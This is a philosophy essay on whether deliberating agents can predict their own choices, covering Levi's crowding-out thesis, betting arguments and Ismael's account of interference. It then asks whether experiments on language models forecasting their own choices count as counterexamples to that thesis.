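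In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) take a much bolder position, rejecting five objections to the idea that models can introspect: that training data offers models no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's fixed knowledge cannot keep up with its changing states, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) distorts self-reports, that models themselves deny having inner experience, and that they merely mimic language. They suggest that models might even introspect more reliably than humans, because their ability to find patterns could give them a better theory of how minds work.

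That suggestion is most plausible if we know ourselves in the way Carruthers describes, by applying a theory of minds to ourselves. A system with a better theory and enough evidence could then know itself better, as a good psychologist may understand a patient better than the patient does. Blandfort and Pawar's results give little sign of this so far. A better theory would improve a model's estimates of its own behavior, but the model would still have to decide what to do.

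A model's fluent talk about itself can't settle the dispute. Ackerman, in *Introspection in LLMs*, points out that a model unable to introspect would still be unlikely to generate sentences such as "I am unable to form self-ascriptive attitudes", because they are presumably rare in its training data. Ackerman's two games don't rely on a model's statements about itself, but they don't show whether the model has any concept of itself. A model that passes a hard question to a teammate may be acting on information about its own network without any idea that the network is its own.

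## The thesis that deliberation excludes predicting one's choice

A tennis player may believe that she will lose her next match because her opponent is better, or because she has decided to lose and save her strength. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, treats these beliefs as answers to different questions. Evidence about the players bears on *whether she will* lose, while her reasons for losing bear on *whether to* lose, which only she can settle.

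Some philosophers and decision theorists think that while she is still deciding whether to lose, she cannot, or should not, predict what she will decide. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". The idea has roots in Immanuel Kant's view that we can see an action either as a natural event with causes or from the perspective of freedom. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, discussed the relation between deciding to do something and being certain that one will do it. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and Levi from the late 1980s, made the bolder claim that a person who is making a choice should not assign even a 60% probability to choosing one way.

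### What the thesis rules out

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates two versions of the thesis. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine. According to the *weak thesis*, you do not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to choosing the red. According to the *strong thesis*, you do not assign any probability to it at all, so you have no *option-credence*, which is a deliberator's own probability that they will choose a given option.

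Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates both theses. He points out that you can be certain you will choose one of the two wines. He also distinguishes probability 0 from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but it is still possible. Levi's weak thesis is therefore that you must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing you fully believe rules it out. On his strong thesis, you assign probability 1 to "red or white" and 0 to "neither", but you assign no probability to "red" or to "white".

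Both versions apply only to the choice you are making now. Levi allows you to assign a probability to what you will order next Tuesday, and your friends can assign one to what you will order tonight.

Someone who defends the thesis may mean that option-credences are impossible, irrational or useless. A single person who forecast a choice while making it would refute the claim that they are impossible. Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading, on which one part of the mind estimates probabilities, another part chooses, and the estimates about current options never reach the part that chooses. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, attacks the claim that option-credences are irrational. Levi himself says that people can have them without incoherence, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. They become incoherent only if we add further assumptions about what probabilities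 are for.

### Levi's betting argument

Decision theorists often measure belief by the bets a person would accept. Suppose you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Then 70 cents is your fair price for the bet, and your *fair betting rate* is that price divided by the payout, or 0.7. On this approach, 0.7 is also the probability you assign to rain.

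Levi applies the method to a person's own choice. Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs, and job *a* is worth 50 to her while job *b* is worth 20, in some unit of value. Someone offers her a bet that pays 100 if she chooses *a*. She now has four options, whose values depend on the price P of the bet:

| Option | Value | If P is 90 | If P is 100 | If P is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose *a* and take the bet | 150 − P | 60 | 50 | 40 |
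| Choose *a* and refuse the bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Choose *b* and take the bet | 20 − P | −70 | −80 | −90 |
| Choose *b* and refuse the bet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Below a price of 100, her best option is to choose *a* and take the bet. At 100 the bet makes no difference to her, and above 100 she should refuse it. So she should pay up to 100, and her betting rate is 100/100 = 1. The argument then runs as follows:

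1. Suppose she has a probability of choosing *a*, and it equals her fair betting rate.
2. That rate is 1, so she is certain that she will choose *a*.
3. By the weak thesis, an act that she is certain not to perform is not one of her options. So *b* is not an option, and she has only *a*.
4. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice.
5. Principles of rational choice are supposed to tell us which of our options to reject. If only acceptable options are ever available, the principles have nothing to do.
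6. To avoid this result, we should reject the supposition in step 1.

Levi does not claim to have derived a contradiction. Someone could accept that a rational person never has an inferior option, but he regards that view as "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". The supposition in step 1 has two parts, that the woman has a probability of choosing *a* and that her betting rate measures it. Levi keeps the link between probability and betting but denies that she has a probability of choosing *a*. His critics accept that she has one but deny that her betting rate measures it.

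Hájek questions the later steps as well. A rational person need not be certain of choosing rationally. Even one who is certain of that may need time to work out which option is best, and the inferior options remain serious possibilities until then. Step 3 also depends on an unusual meaning of "option". Levi counts something as an option only if the person's beliefs leave it open, so if you are certain that you will order the red wine, the white is not an option, even though you are still able to order it. Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial.

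### Whether a bet on one's own choice measures belief

Rabinowicz's main reply is that being willing to choose *a* together with the bet differs from being willing to take the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't be happy to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, if the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she won't choose *a*, the bet on its own is worth 90 to her. If she paid 100 for it, she could at best get her money back, and on average she would lose 10.

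Levi answers that his example leaves no room for this doubt. "Choose *a* and take the bet" is one of her options, and regarding something as an option means believing that it will happen if one chooses it. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to treat the choice of job as outside her control, as if she were betting on a stranger's choice. She might then assign a probability to *a*, but she would no longer be deliberating about it. Levi also denies that one betting rate for *a* is correct in every situation in which somebody might offer the bet.

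He is right that she can settle both matters at once. But she can believe that any decision she makes will take effect and still wonder which one she will make, and the argument doesn't remove that uncertainty.

The two-job example gives another reason to distrust the method. Suppose the bet pays 100 if she chooses the worse job, *b*. Taking *b* with this bet is worth 120 − P, which is more than the 50 she gets from *a* as long as P is below 70. So she should pay up to 70 for a bet on *b* and, if offered the other bet instead, up to 100 for a bet on *a*. Those prices would imply probabilities of 0.7 and 1, even though she can't choose both jobs.

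Spohn had made a similar observation in 1977. Whether to bet on one's own act depends on the net gain, because a large enough gain can make the act the best one. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an act A worth 4 less than its alternative. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a gain of 5, which is enough to make A worth doing. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 brings a gain of only 2, so it isn't worth taking. The price is two thirds of the payout in both cases, so no fixed betting rate can describe this pattern.

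Spohn and Levi infer that we should not assign probabilities to acts under deliberation. Rabinowicz agrees that deliberators have no betting rates for their current options, but concludes that we need another way to measure their beliefs. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he could win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the confidence it is meant to measure, but this doesn't show that he had no expectation before anyone offered it.

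Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the woman's motives for choosing. She agrees on a price for a bet that pays 100 if she chooses *a*, with no idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose her probability of choosing *a* is 0.7. At a price of 60, buying is worth 70 − 60 = 10 to her and selling is worth −10. At 70, both are worth 0. If she guards against the worse case, she will agree only to a price of 70, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz concedes that people are hardly ever so ignorant of what the other party will demand, so the procedure is impractical. But it shows that an option-credence could in principle affect behavior.

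### Whether option-credences do any work

Spohn's simpler argument doesn't depend on bets. To decide what to do, you need to know how good the possible results of each act are and how likely they are if you perform it. Decision theorists write the *expected utility* of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ_i P(S_i | A) × U(A, S_i)

where the S_i are the possible states of the world, P(S_i | A) is the probability of a state given the act, and U(A, S_i) is how good it is to perform A in that state. The probability of A itself appears nowhere. The decision maker picks the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may", so Spohn sees no sense in giving him a probability for it.

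Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory needs probabilities for the agent's own acts, because it defines P(S | A), the probability of S given an act A, as P(S and A) / P(A). This ratio has no value unless P(A) has one. Rabinowicz and Hájek think we can treat the conditional probability as basic instead. For example, you can judge how likely the red wine is to give you a headache if you drink it without judging how likely you are to drink it.

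Levi draws further consequences. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it forecast that you would take that box alone, leaving a second box that certainly contains a thousand. Suppose its forecasts are 99% reliable either way, and you think there is a 60% chance that it forecast one box. You are then committed to a probability of

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.598

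that you will take one box. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. Some of game theory would also have to change. In Robert Aumann's account of correlated equilibrium, for example, the players share probabilities for every combination of actions, including their own.

Rabinowicz objects to Spohn that uselessness would be a poor reason to discard a probability you already have. If you thought this morning that you would probably order the red, and you still remember why, sitting down to choose doesn't undermine your evidence. A forecast may also save effort, since you needn't spend long on an option that looks unattractive and that you will very probably reject.

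Forecasts can also change what it is best to do. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death is waiting in the city where it predicted he would be. Suppose the prediction is certain to be correct. If he is 70% confident that he will go to Aleppo, he should be 70% confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. As he leans toward Damascus, Death becomes more likely to be there, and Aleppo looks safer again. Hájek describes how Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius build theories of deliberation on this kind of feedback. A person starts with a probability for each option, works out the expected utilities, raises the probabilities of the better options, and repeats. Here the man's probabilities settle at 50% for each city.

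A defender of Spohn could say that the man needs to know only which way he is leaning, and that an inclination is not yet a belief about what he will do. Spohn's conclusion would still not follow, because something can exist even if it is useless for choosing. Hájek cites a parallel from Edward Elliott. Standard decision theory does not use the value that an event outside our control has apart from our acts, yet people plainly prefer some such events to others.

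### Credences that vanish and return

Hájek also argues that the strong thesis has strange results over time. Suppose this afternoon you think there is a 50% chance you will order red wine tonight. At seven you start to deliberate, and according to the thesis your probability disappears. When you have decided, it comes back, now close to 1. Bayesians hold that people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence, by a rule called conditionalization, but at seven you lose yours without getting any new evidence.

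The thesis would also rule out probabilities for some events other than the choice itself. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigned to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so the thesis implies that he can have neither while he deliberates.

People also seem able to compare how likely their options are. At seven o'clock, Hájek judges that he is more likely to have red wine with dinner than to have red wine followed by port. This example proves little, because anyone can see that having both cannot be more likely than having red wine, whether or not they have a probability for either. His example of someone slowly deciding between two universities is harder to dismiss. When the dean of one adds $10,000 to its salary offer, it seems natural for them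 to think, while still undecided, that they have become more likely to go there.

The thesis has its strangest consequences when a person does not know whose choice they are considering. You might predict somebody's choice from what you know of their options and habits, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if you then had to give up your prediction. Or suppose you know that you are one of two people facing a choice, and you give yourself a 0.1% chance of being the second. If you are the second, then having a probability for what the second person will do breaks the rule against assigning probabilities to your own choice, and you have no way of finding out that you are breaking it.

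Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps in belief are ordinary. When an airport arrivals board refreshes, it shows no arrival time for a few seconds. There is a similar gap when a detective called Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, finds new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and she has no new figure yet. Her beliefs about whether the butler will strike again are also suspended, like Hájek's belief about his wife.

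This reply makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberators must have them. Marple could keep 75% as a provisional figure, as Liu and Price acknowledge. Her case also differs from a choice because she reaches a new probability by weighing evidence, whereas you learn that you will have the red wine by deciding to have it.

### Beliefs that come true because one holds them

The decision theorist James Joyce argued in 2002 that we cannot understand free action without option-credences. On his account, a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. The woman with two job offers may begin equally confident that she will decide on *a* and that she will decide on *b*. As she comes to see the advantages of *a*, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she becomes certain, she has decided.

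Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive is ordinarily wishful thinking. Joyce argues that it is not when the belief is about what one will choose, because the growing belief helps to bring about the decision and so supplies its own evidence. A person deliberating freely may also set aside other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as her past choices. Joyce calls this *evidential autonomy*. He agrees with Spohn that an option-credence is never a reason for acting, and says that it is always a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

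Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce and Levi disagree far less than it appears. They trace Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined a person's degrees of belief by the gambles the person would choose. They compare the options in his model to a bank of switches that the person sets freely, and her settings reveal what she believes about everything else. A gamble on how she sets a switch only adds a reward for setting it that way, so Ramsey's model has no place for a probability that she will set it that way. Ramsey calls a person's own present act "something it is within our power to make true or false", so it is not something for her to find out.

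Joyce puts into the category of belief some of what Ramsey treats as intention. According to Liu and Price, this leads each side to use the same words differently:

| Word | Ramsey and Levi | Joyce |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A state that responds to evidence about the world | May also be a state that makes itself true |
| Intention | A separate state, from which the person can then learn what she will do | Partly a belief about what she will do |
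| Prediction | An estimate based on evidence | Any belief about what she will do, including one she forms by deciding |

Joyce says that deliberators predict their acts, by which he means that they are forming intentions, and Levi would not deny this. Levi's claim is that deliberators cannot estimate their acts from evidence in the ordinary way, and Joyce accepts something very similar in his principle of evidential autonomy.

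Liu and Price defend what they take to be the common core of the thesis, that deliberating is a way to find out what one will do and that, while a person is deliberating, it replaces finding out from evidence. They see this as a case of transparency, in which one answers a question about one's own mind by considering its subject matter. Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question with an order and the second with a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question now repeats the first, since he can answer both only by making up his mind.

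While the guest deliberates, his phone could forecast his order from his past breakfasts. Liu and Price accept that if we count the guest and his phone as one agent, that agent has an option-credence while it deliberates. They prefer to reserve "agent" for whoever takes responsibility for the order, and the phone does not take responsibility.

The diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well, but some of the dispute is not merely verbal. Joyce says that a deliberator *may* set aside evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price make the stronger claim that she has stopped weighing such evidence altogether. Hájek thinks she has more of it than anyone else, because she can notice a slight inclination toward the red wine before anyone else could. Defining "belief" would not settle whether a forecast based on evidence can persist while a person makes up their mind.

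### Being certain of a choice one has still to make

Hieronymi argues that deliberation can continue even when a person is completely certain what they will choose. Suppose your best friend tells you that you are going to adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgment of you, and you reply, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is momentous, and you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to see them. You are confident that you will adopt, but you have not yet decided to. As you slowly come to appreciate the reasons for adopting, you need not forget what your friend said, and you may think how well your friend knows you.

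The example uses a friend's testimony because, if you predicted your choice by going through the reasons yourself, an opponent could say that you were certain because you had already decided. Here you rely on your friend's judgment instead.

Someone may object that a person who is choosing must regard the future as open, and so cannot sensibly regard it as certain. Hieronymi replies that "open" need only mean that the outcome depends on the decision. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of causing a fatal illness, and nothing you do can change that chance, the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. In the adoption case, the outcome does depend on your decision, and you are certain of the outcome because you are certain how you will decide.

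These cases count heavily against the weak thesis as a claim about what is possible or rational. A defender could reply that you must stop being certain whenever you seriously consider a reason not to adopt, but that seems true of only some deliberators. The cases are weaker evidence against the claim that option-credences are useless, because your friend's prediction gives you no reason to adopt, and you still have to find those reasons yourself.

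### The marathon

Most of these examples concern choices that are easy to carry out. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, replies to Hájek that the real difficulty appears when acting is hard, and borrows a case from Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise is thinking about running a marathon, which would take months of training. Believing that she will keep this resolution seems to go against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. The same problem arises for anyone who promises lifelong fidelity or tries to give up smoking.

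In a second version of the case, she is sure to do the training but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker who wanted only to predict whether she will run would offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks that the woman herself should not treat them alike, because she can decide to keep training but cannot decide to win the lottery. If she regards her own perseverance as a matter of luck, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may help cause the failure she predicts.

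This gives some substance to an argument that Hájek had parodied as vague talk about agency and free will. On one version of the argument, predicting your own act means treating yourself as an object pushed around by outside causes, while deliberating requires you to think of yourself as an agent. Hájek objects that your friends can predict what you will do without denying that you are an agent. Vavova answers that even your friends ignore your agency when they predict your act, but that this does no harm because they are not deciding what you will do.

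But Vavova thinks the woman's record is still relevant to how she should go about quitting. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to stop without any support, or in the middle of a stressful month, and so make failure nearly certain. Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction to the extent that the act is hard. Deliberators can rationally assign probabilities to what they will do, but these don't bear on their thinking as they would on an observer's.

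Vavova offers two tentative ways to make this precise. The woman might be more confident of success than the 30% record suggests, because success is up to her. Or she might accept 30% as the best estimate but hold it less firmly than she would in the lottery. The first proposal is doubtful because her earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them. The record therefore already reflects whatever difference her control makes. She can improve her chances by finding a training partner, but then the bookmaker should change the odds too. The example gives better support for using the forecast differently than for changing the number.

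Levi's thesis also does not cover the marathon case. He allows people to predict their future choices, and whether the woman keeps training depends on dozens of choices she has yet to face. The case raises the separate question of how far a person may rely on predictions of her own later conduct when making plans.

Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), argues against a blanket ban on using predictions of one's own behavior in deliberation, but thinks there are limits. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects that he will sooner or later reveal one a friend has told him. In one version, he tells the secret now because it will amuse people, and reasons that he would have told it eventually anyway. In another, he tells it now to people with whom it will do little damage, because he expects he would otherwise blurt it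 out where it would do much more. Pierre makes the same prediction in both versions, but White objects only to the first, in which Pierre uses his weakness as an excuse to take a benefit that a more loyal friend would have had to give up.

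## Whether models' self-predictions conflict with the thesis

Language models predict their own choices whenever someone asks, and some of these predictions are accurate. If nobody can predict a choice while deliberating about it, the models look like counterexamples. The argument for a conflict goes like this:

1. A language model that reasons about a choice is deliberating.
2. While it deliberates, it has an accurate forecast of what it will choose.
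3. According to the crowding-out thesis, a deliberator has no such forecast.
4. So the thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the experiments support the second premise much less than they seem to, and the third premise is true of only one version of the thesis.

### Whether a model deliberates

We assume for the sake of argument that a model deliberates when it writes out considerations for and against its options and gives an answer that depends on them. This assumption helps the argument for a conflict, because the thesis applies only to agents that deliberate. If models never deliberate, their self-predictions are irrelevant to it.

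In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a system can be predictable and still have free will. If so, accurate forecasts of a model's behavior don't show that it has no real choice, even at temperature 0, where the weights and the prompt fix the output. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and does what it does because of those goals and beliefs. For example, friends who know that List dislikes alcoholic drinks can predict that List will order something else at a restaurant. List still has a choice, and the friends can predict it because they understand List's reasons.

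List responds to the point about determinism by arguing that what counts as possible depends on how we describe a system. Only one output can come next if we describe every operation in the computer, but a description of just the system's goals and information fits many different low-level states, which may lead to different outputs. List thinks the second kind of description is the relevant one, provided it explains the system clearly better than a description without choices would. A simple chess program fails this test, because a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well.

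List's example is a good reply to anyone who infers from a model's predictability that it doesn't choose. But it doesn't count against the crowding-out thesis, because List's friends make the predictions, and Levi agrees that friends may assign probabilities to what someone will order. The thesis is about whether List himself may do so while he is still deciding.

### What would count as a counterexample

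The thesis has been read as saying that forecasts of one's current choice are impossible, irrational or useless. Only the first reading implies that no deliberator has such a forecast. If the forecasts are merely irrational, a deliberator who makes one violates a norm of rationality but doesn't refute the thesis. Levi calls them useless, not impossible, so a model that forecast its choice while deliberating would refute Levi only if the forecast was also rational and helped the model work out how good its options were.

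The second premise also requires that the forecast and the deliberation concern the same choice and happen at the same time. Whether they do depends on when the model makes the forecast. The table applies Levi's versions of the weak and strong theses to four cases.

| When the model makes the forecast | Weak thesis | Strong thesis | Have experiments tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In another conversation, about a hypothetical prompt | Allows any forecast | Allows any forecast | Yes, many times |
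| Before it starts to reason | Allows any forecast | Allows any forecast | Yes, but the forecast and the reasoning were in separate runs |
| In the middle of its reasoning | Forbids certainty | Forbids any probability | No |
| Earlier in the conversation where it then chooses | Forbids certainty that lasts into the deliberation | Forbids any probability that lasts into the deliberation | Only for questionnaires about general behavior |

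### Forecasts about another conversation

In Binder and colleagues' experiments, one run of the model predicts something about its choice, such as whether it would favor wealth in a business dilemma. Another run receives the dilemma and chooses. The predicting run does not have to decide what to do in the dilemma, just as a person can estimate what they will order next Tuesday without deciding now. Even perfect accuracy would therefore not conflict with either version of the thesis.

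The forecasting run might count as deliberating if it works out the choice internally and reports some property of it. In that case, the forecast comes at the end of the deliberation, which is consistent with the thesis. A person who has just decided on the red wine may likewise be certain of ordering it. A conflict would require a forecast that the model has while the choice is still unsettled.

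The strong thesis has an awkward consequence for systems with copies. Hájek imagines having a twin who faces the same decision and who he believes will choose the same way. The strong thesis then rules out his assigning a probability to the twin's choice while he deliberates. This case is far-fetched for people, but a language model may answer the same question in thousands of conversations at once. If it believed that its copies would choose as it does, it would have to give up its forecasts about all of them whenever it began to deliberate. This doesn't happen in the standard experiments, because the run that makes the forecast isn't choosing anything. Researchers could create the situation by asking a model to settle a dilemma and, in the same stretch of reasoning, estimate what a copy of it will decide.

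### Forecasts made before reasoning

Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 forecast its verdicts on ethical dilemmas before doing any reasoning. This is consistent with both versions of the thesis, because the model was not deliberating when it made the forecasts. In this experiment, the forecasting and the reasoning took place in separate runs.

A person who forecasts in the morning a choice they will make in the evening usually remembers the forecast when they choose. With a model, the experimenters decide whether to keep the forecast in the conversation. It may affect the model's choice if they keep it, but has no effect on the model's reasoning if they delete it.

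Hájek argues that the strong thesis is a problem even for forecasts made in advance. According to the Reflection principle, your probability for something now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have for it later. If you expect to have no probability once you start deliberating, there is no such average. A defender of the thesis can reply that Reflection should apply only to times when you will have a probability, such as after the decision. Suppose you now think there is a 70% chance that you will end up certain of choosing A and a 30% chance that you will end up certain of choosing B. Your expected probability for A is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which matches a 70% forecast that you will choose A. This reply works, but it limits Reflection more than many Bayesians want.

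A model may also have made its choice before it starts reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues could decode some decisions to call a tool from the models' activations before any reasoning, and when they steered the activations away from the decision, the models reasoned for longer. If a model has already decided, its forecast reports that decision, which the thesis also allows.

On other tasks there is no sign of an early decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B invented puzzles with several possible answers. The model reached the right answer in 98.7% of 1,040 runs, but before the model began to reason, a probe could identify that answer only 17.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would (18.0%). A better probe might have identified it more often. A forecast made before the reasoning doesn't conflict with the thesis, whether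 or not the choice is already settled.

### Forecasts in the middle of reasoning

Suppose a model is deciding whether to advise someone to tell a friend a painful truth. It has written down reasons on both sides but reached no conclusion. It then writes that there is a 70% chance it will recommend telling the friend, and goes on weighing the reasons. This prediction conflicts with the strong thesis. It would conflict with the weak thesis only if the model were certain, since at 70% both recommendations remain possible.

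Such a forecast is interesting only if it is more than a report of which way the model is leaning. Hieronymi gives an example of a correct forecast that contradicts what the person wants and has decided at the time. Someone who keeps skipping their morning walk pays neuroscientists to make them decide to walk at 7:30 every day. One morning they notice the cold weather and the warm coffee, and decide to stay on the couch. They remain confident that they will change their mind at 7:30, and they do.

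Researchers have studied models in the middle of reasoning, but not in a way that produces forecasts like this. Two methods in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) come close. One was to cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and make it answer in a single token, which reveals the model's current leaning by ending its deliberation. The other was to show unfinished reasoning to Gemini-2.5-Flash and ask which answer the first model would most likely reach if it continued, so the forecaster is an outsider, like the friends whose predictions Levi allows.

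Many other researchers train probes to read a model's final answer from its activations during reasoning. Han and colleagues show that a successful probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than knowledge of its final answer. They examined Qwen3.5-4B just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate, in runs where it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. Another probe, trained at the same points to identify the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing.

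The probe could read the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was instead easier to read than the next candidate. They had changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the result. Their study shows that reading an answer with a probe isn't enough to establish that the model has decided on it, and it leaves open how often models decide early.

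Even a perfect probe would not settle the philosophical question. It would show that the network contains information about the eventual choice, but the experimenter would be using that information to make the forecast. Similarly, friends may be able to tell from someone's face what they have decided before that person is aware of having decided.

### Forecasts that stay in the conversation

If a model predicts its choice and then makes it in the same conversation, the prediction can change the choice. In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, the questionnaires about sycophancy probably changed behavior in a similar way.

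Suppose a model announces a probability p that it will side with the user in a dispute. Suppose also that announcing p makes the actual chance

r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

An announcement of 0% gives a chance of 20%, and an announcement of 100% gives a chance of 70%. An announcement p is accurate only if it equals the resulting chance, r(p). Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so the only accurate announcement is 40%.

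Suppose the model sides with the user 30% of the time when it announces no forecast. A forecast of 30% is correct as long as nobody puts it in the conversation, but announcing it raises the chance to 35%. If the model then announces 35%, the chance becomes 37.5%. Each such correction halves the gap between the announced figure and 40%, the one forecast that stays correct when announced. Someone who knew the model's ordinary behavior perfectly would still announce the wrong figure unless they also knew how the model reacts to announcements.

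More generally, if the chance is a + bp, the accurate announcement is a / (1 − b), provided that b is less than 1 and the result is between 0 and 1. Here b measures how strongly the announcement affects the choice. If b is 0, the announcement has no effect and is purely a forecast. If a is 0 and b is 1, the chance becomes whatever the model announces, so every announcement is accurate. Accuracy is then no evidence of foresight, and announcing "100%" is much like making a decision.

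Experimenters could measure b by writing the announcements themselves, inserting a forecast of 10% in half of the conversations and 90% in the other half. In the example above, the model would then side with the user in 25% and 65% of cases, respectively. The announcements differ by 80 points and the behavior by 40, so b is 0.5. Without such a measurement, we can't tell whether a correct announcement predicted the choice or helped to cause it.

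Both versions of the thesis allow the model to write the announcement before it starts deliberating. They restrict whether the model may keep treating the number as its own probability while it deliberates. Hájek reports that the philosopher Huw Price has suggested a compromise, on which deliberators may have such probabilities but in a "muted" form that does not guide their decisions. If b is 0.5, the announcement is guiding the decision. But a number that the experimenters inserted might have the same effect, so the measurement would show the influence of the text, and the model might not believe the number at all.

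### When no forecast can be right

A forecast can be accurate even if the agent tends to act against it. Suppose announcing a probability p for an act makes its actual probability 0.8 − 0.6p. A higher forecast then makes the act less likely, but a forecast of 50% is accurate. An accurate forecast always exists if the actual probability changes without jumps as p changes. At p = 0 the actual probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1.

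This reasoning fails if the agent's reaction is abrupt. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) describes a rebel named Bob and a machine that is 99% accurate at predicting what he will do when he doesn't see its predictions. If the machine shows Bob a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it. If it shows him a lower probability, he does. His chance of doing it therefore drops from 100% to 0 when the announced probability reaches 50%, so no announcement is accurate. Similarly, a deterministic agent that always does the opposite of the yes-or-no forecast it sees makes either forecast false.

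Askell uses the example to argue that deliberation *limits* prediction. If agents are free to choose, we can't always predict what they will do, even if we have full information about them and they never choose at random. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows many accurate self-predictions, but stronger because it also applies to predictions by outsiders.

The argument rests on three assumptions that cannot all be true. Askell calls them Prediction, Rebellion and Co-implementation:

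- **Prediction:** some process always predicts accurately what any process will do.
- **Rebellion:** some process, when given a prediction of its own behavior, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can connect the two, so that the rebel receives the prediction.

Askell compares the problem to two others with the same structure. In the halting problem, we give up the counterpart of Prediction, because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the paradox of a time traveler who tries to kill their own grandfather, we usually give up the counterpart of Rebellion.

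Bob might also try to rebel against his own predictions. Askell thinks Bob might always fail if he can't help forming an accurate forecast between intending to act and acting. A language model's written forecast is easier to rebel against because the words stay in the conversation. An experimenter can tell a model to forecast its next answer by writing "yes" or "no", and then to give the opposite answer. If the model follows the instruction, its written forecast will always be wrong.

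But only the forecast that the model reads has to be wrong. An observer who sees the model write "yes" can accurately predict that it will answer "no", as long as the observer doesn't tell the model. The same model could make this prediction in another conversation. Even when no forecast can be accurate, an agent may have an inaccurate one. The strong thesis rules out inaccurate forecasts too, so Askell's claim doesn't establish that thesis.

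Bob's case also challenges Joyce's claim that "I am likely to do this" is never a reason for doing it. Askell replies that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, he has good reason to consider what he is likely to do. His forecast then affects how much he will enjoy each option, so it is useful even by Levi's standard.

### Interference

Ismael gives a general account of such cases in *The Open Universe*. Suppose a computer can answer any factual question, and we ask it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It can't answer truthfully. If it displays "no", its answer is "no", so it should have displayed "yes". If it displays "yes", its answer isn't "no", so it is wrong again. The computer isn't missing any information, since another computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at another time. Ismael calls this *interference*, meaning that the act of answering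 changes the fact the answer is about. Interference can also be positive. If we ask the computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays will be correct.

Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes interference from ignorance and from disturbance. If something blocks your view, you are ignorant of a fact that exists regardless of what you think. If you let air out of a tire while measuring its pressure, you disturb the pressure, but it had a definite value beforehand. An election forecast that changes how people vote is a case of interference, because the result depends partly on the forecast.

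Ismael concludes that agents can't treat their own future choices as settled facts to be known, because they can use any prediction as a reason to do something else. For example, suppose you spend a night deciding on the cautious option, your partner says they knew you would, and you angrily do the opposite. Ismael's argument is a better reason to think deliberating and predicting are in tension than the argument from bets, because it doesn't depend on how we measure belief.

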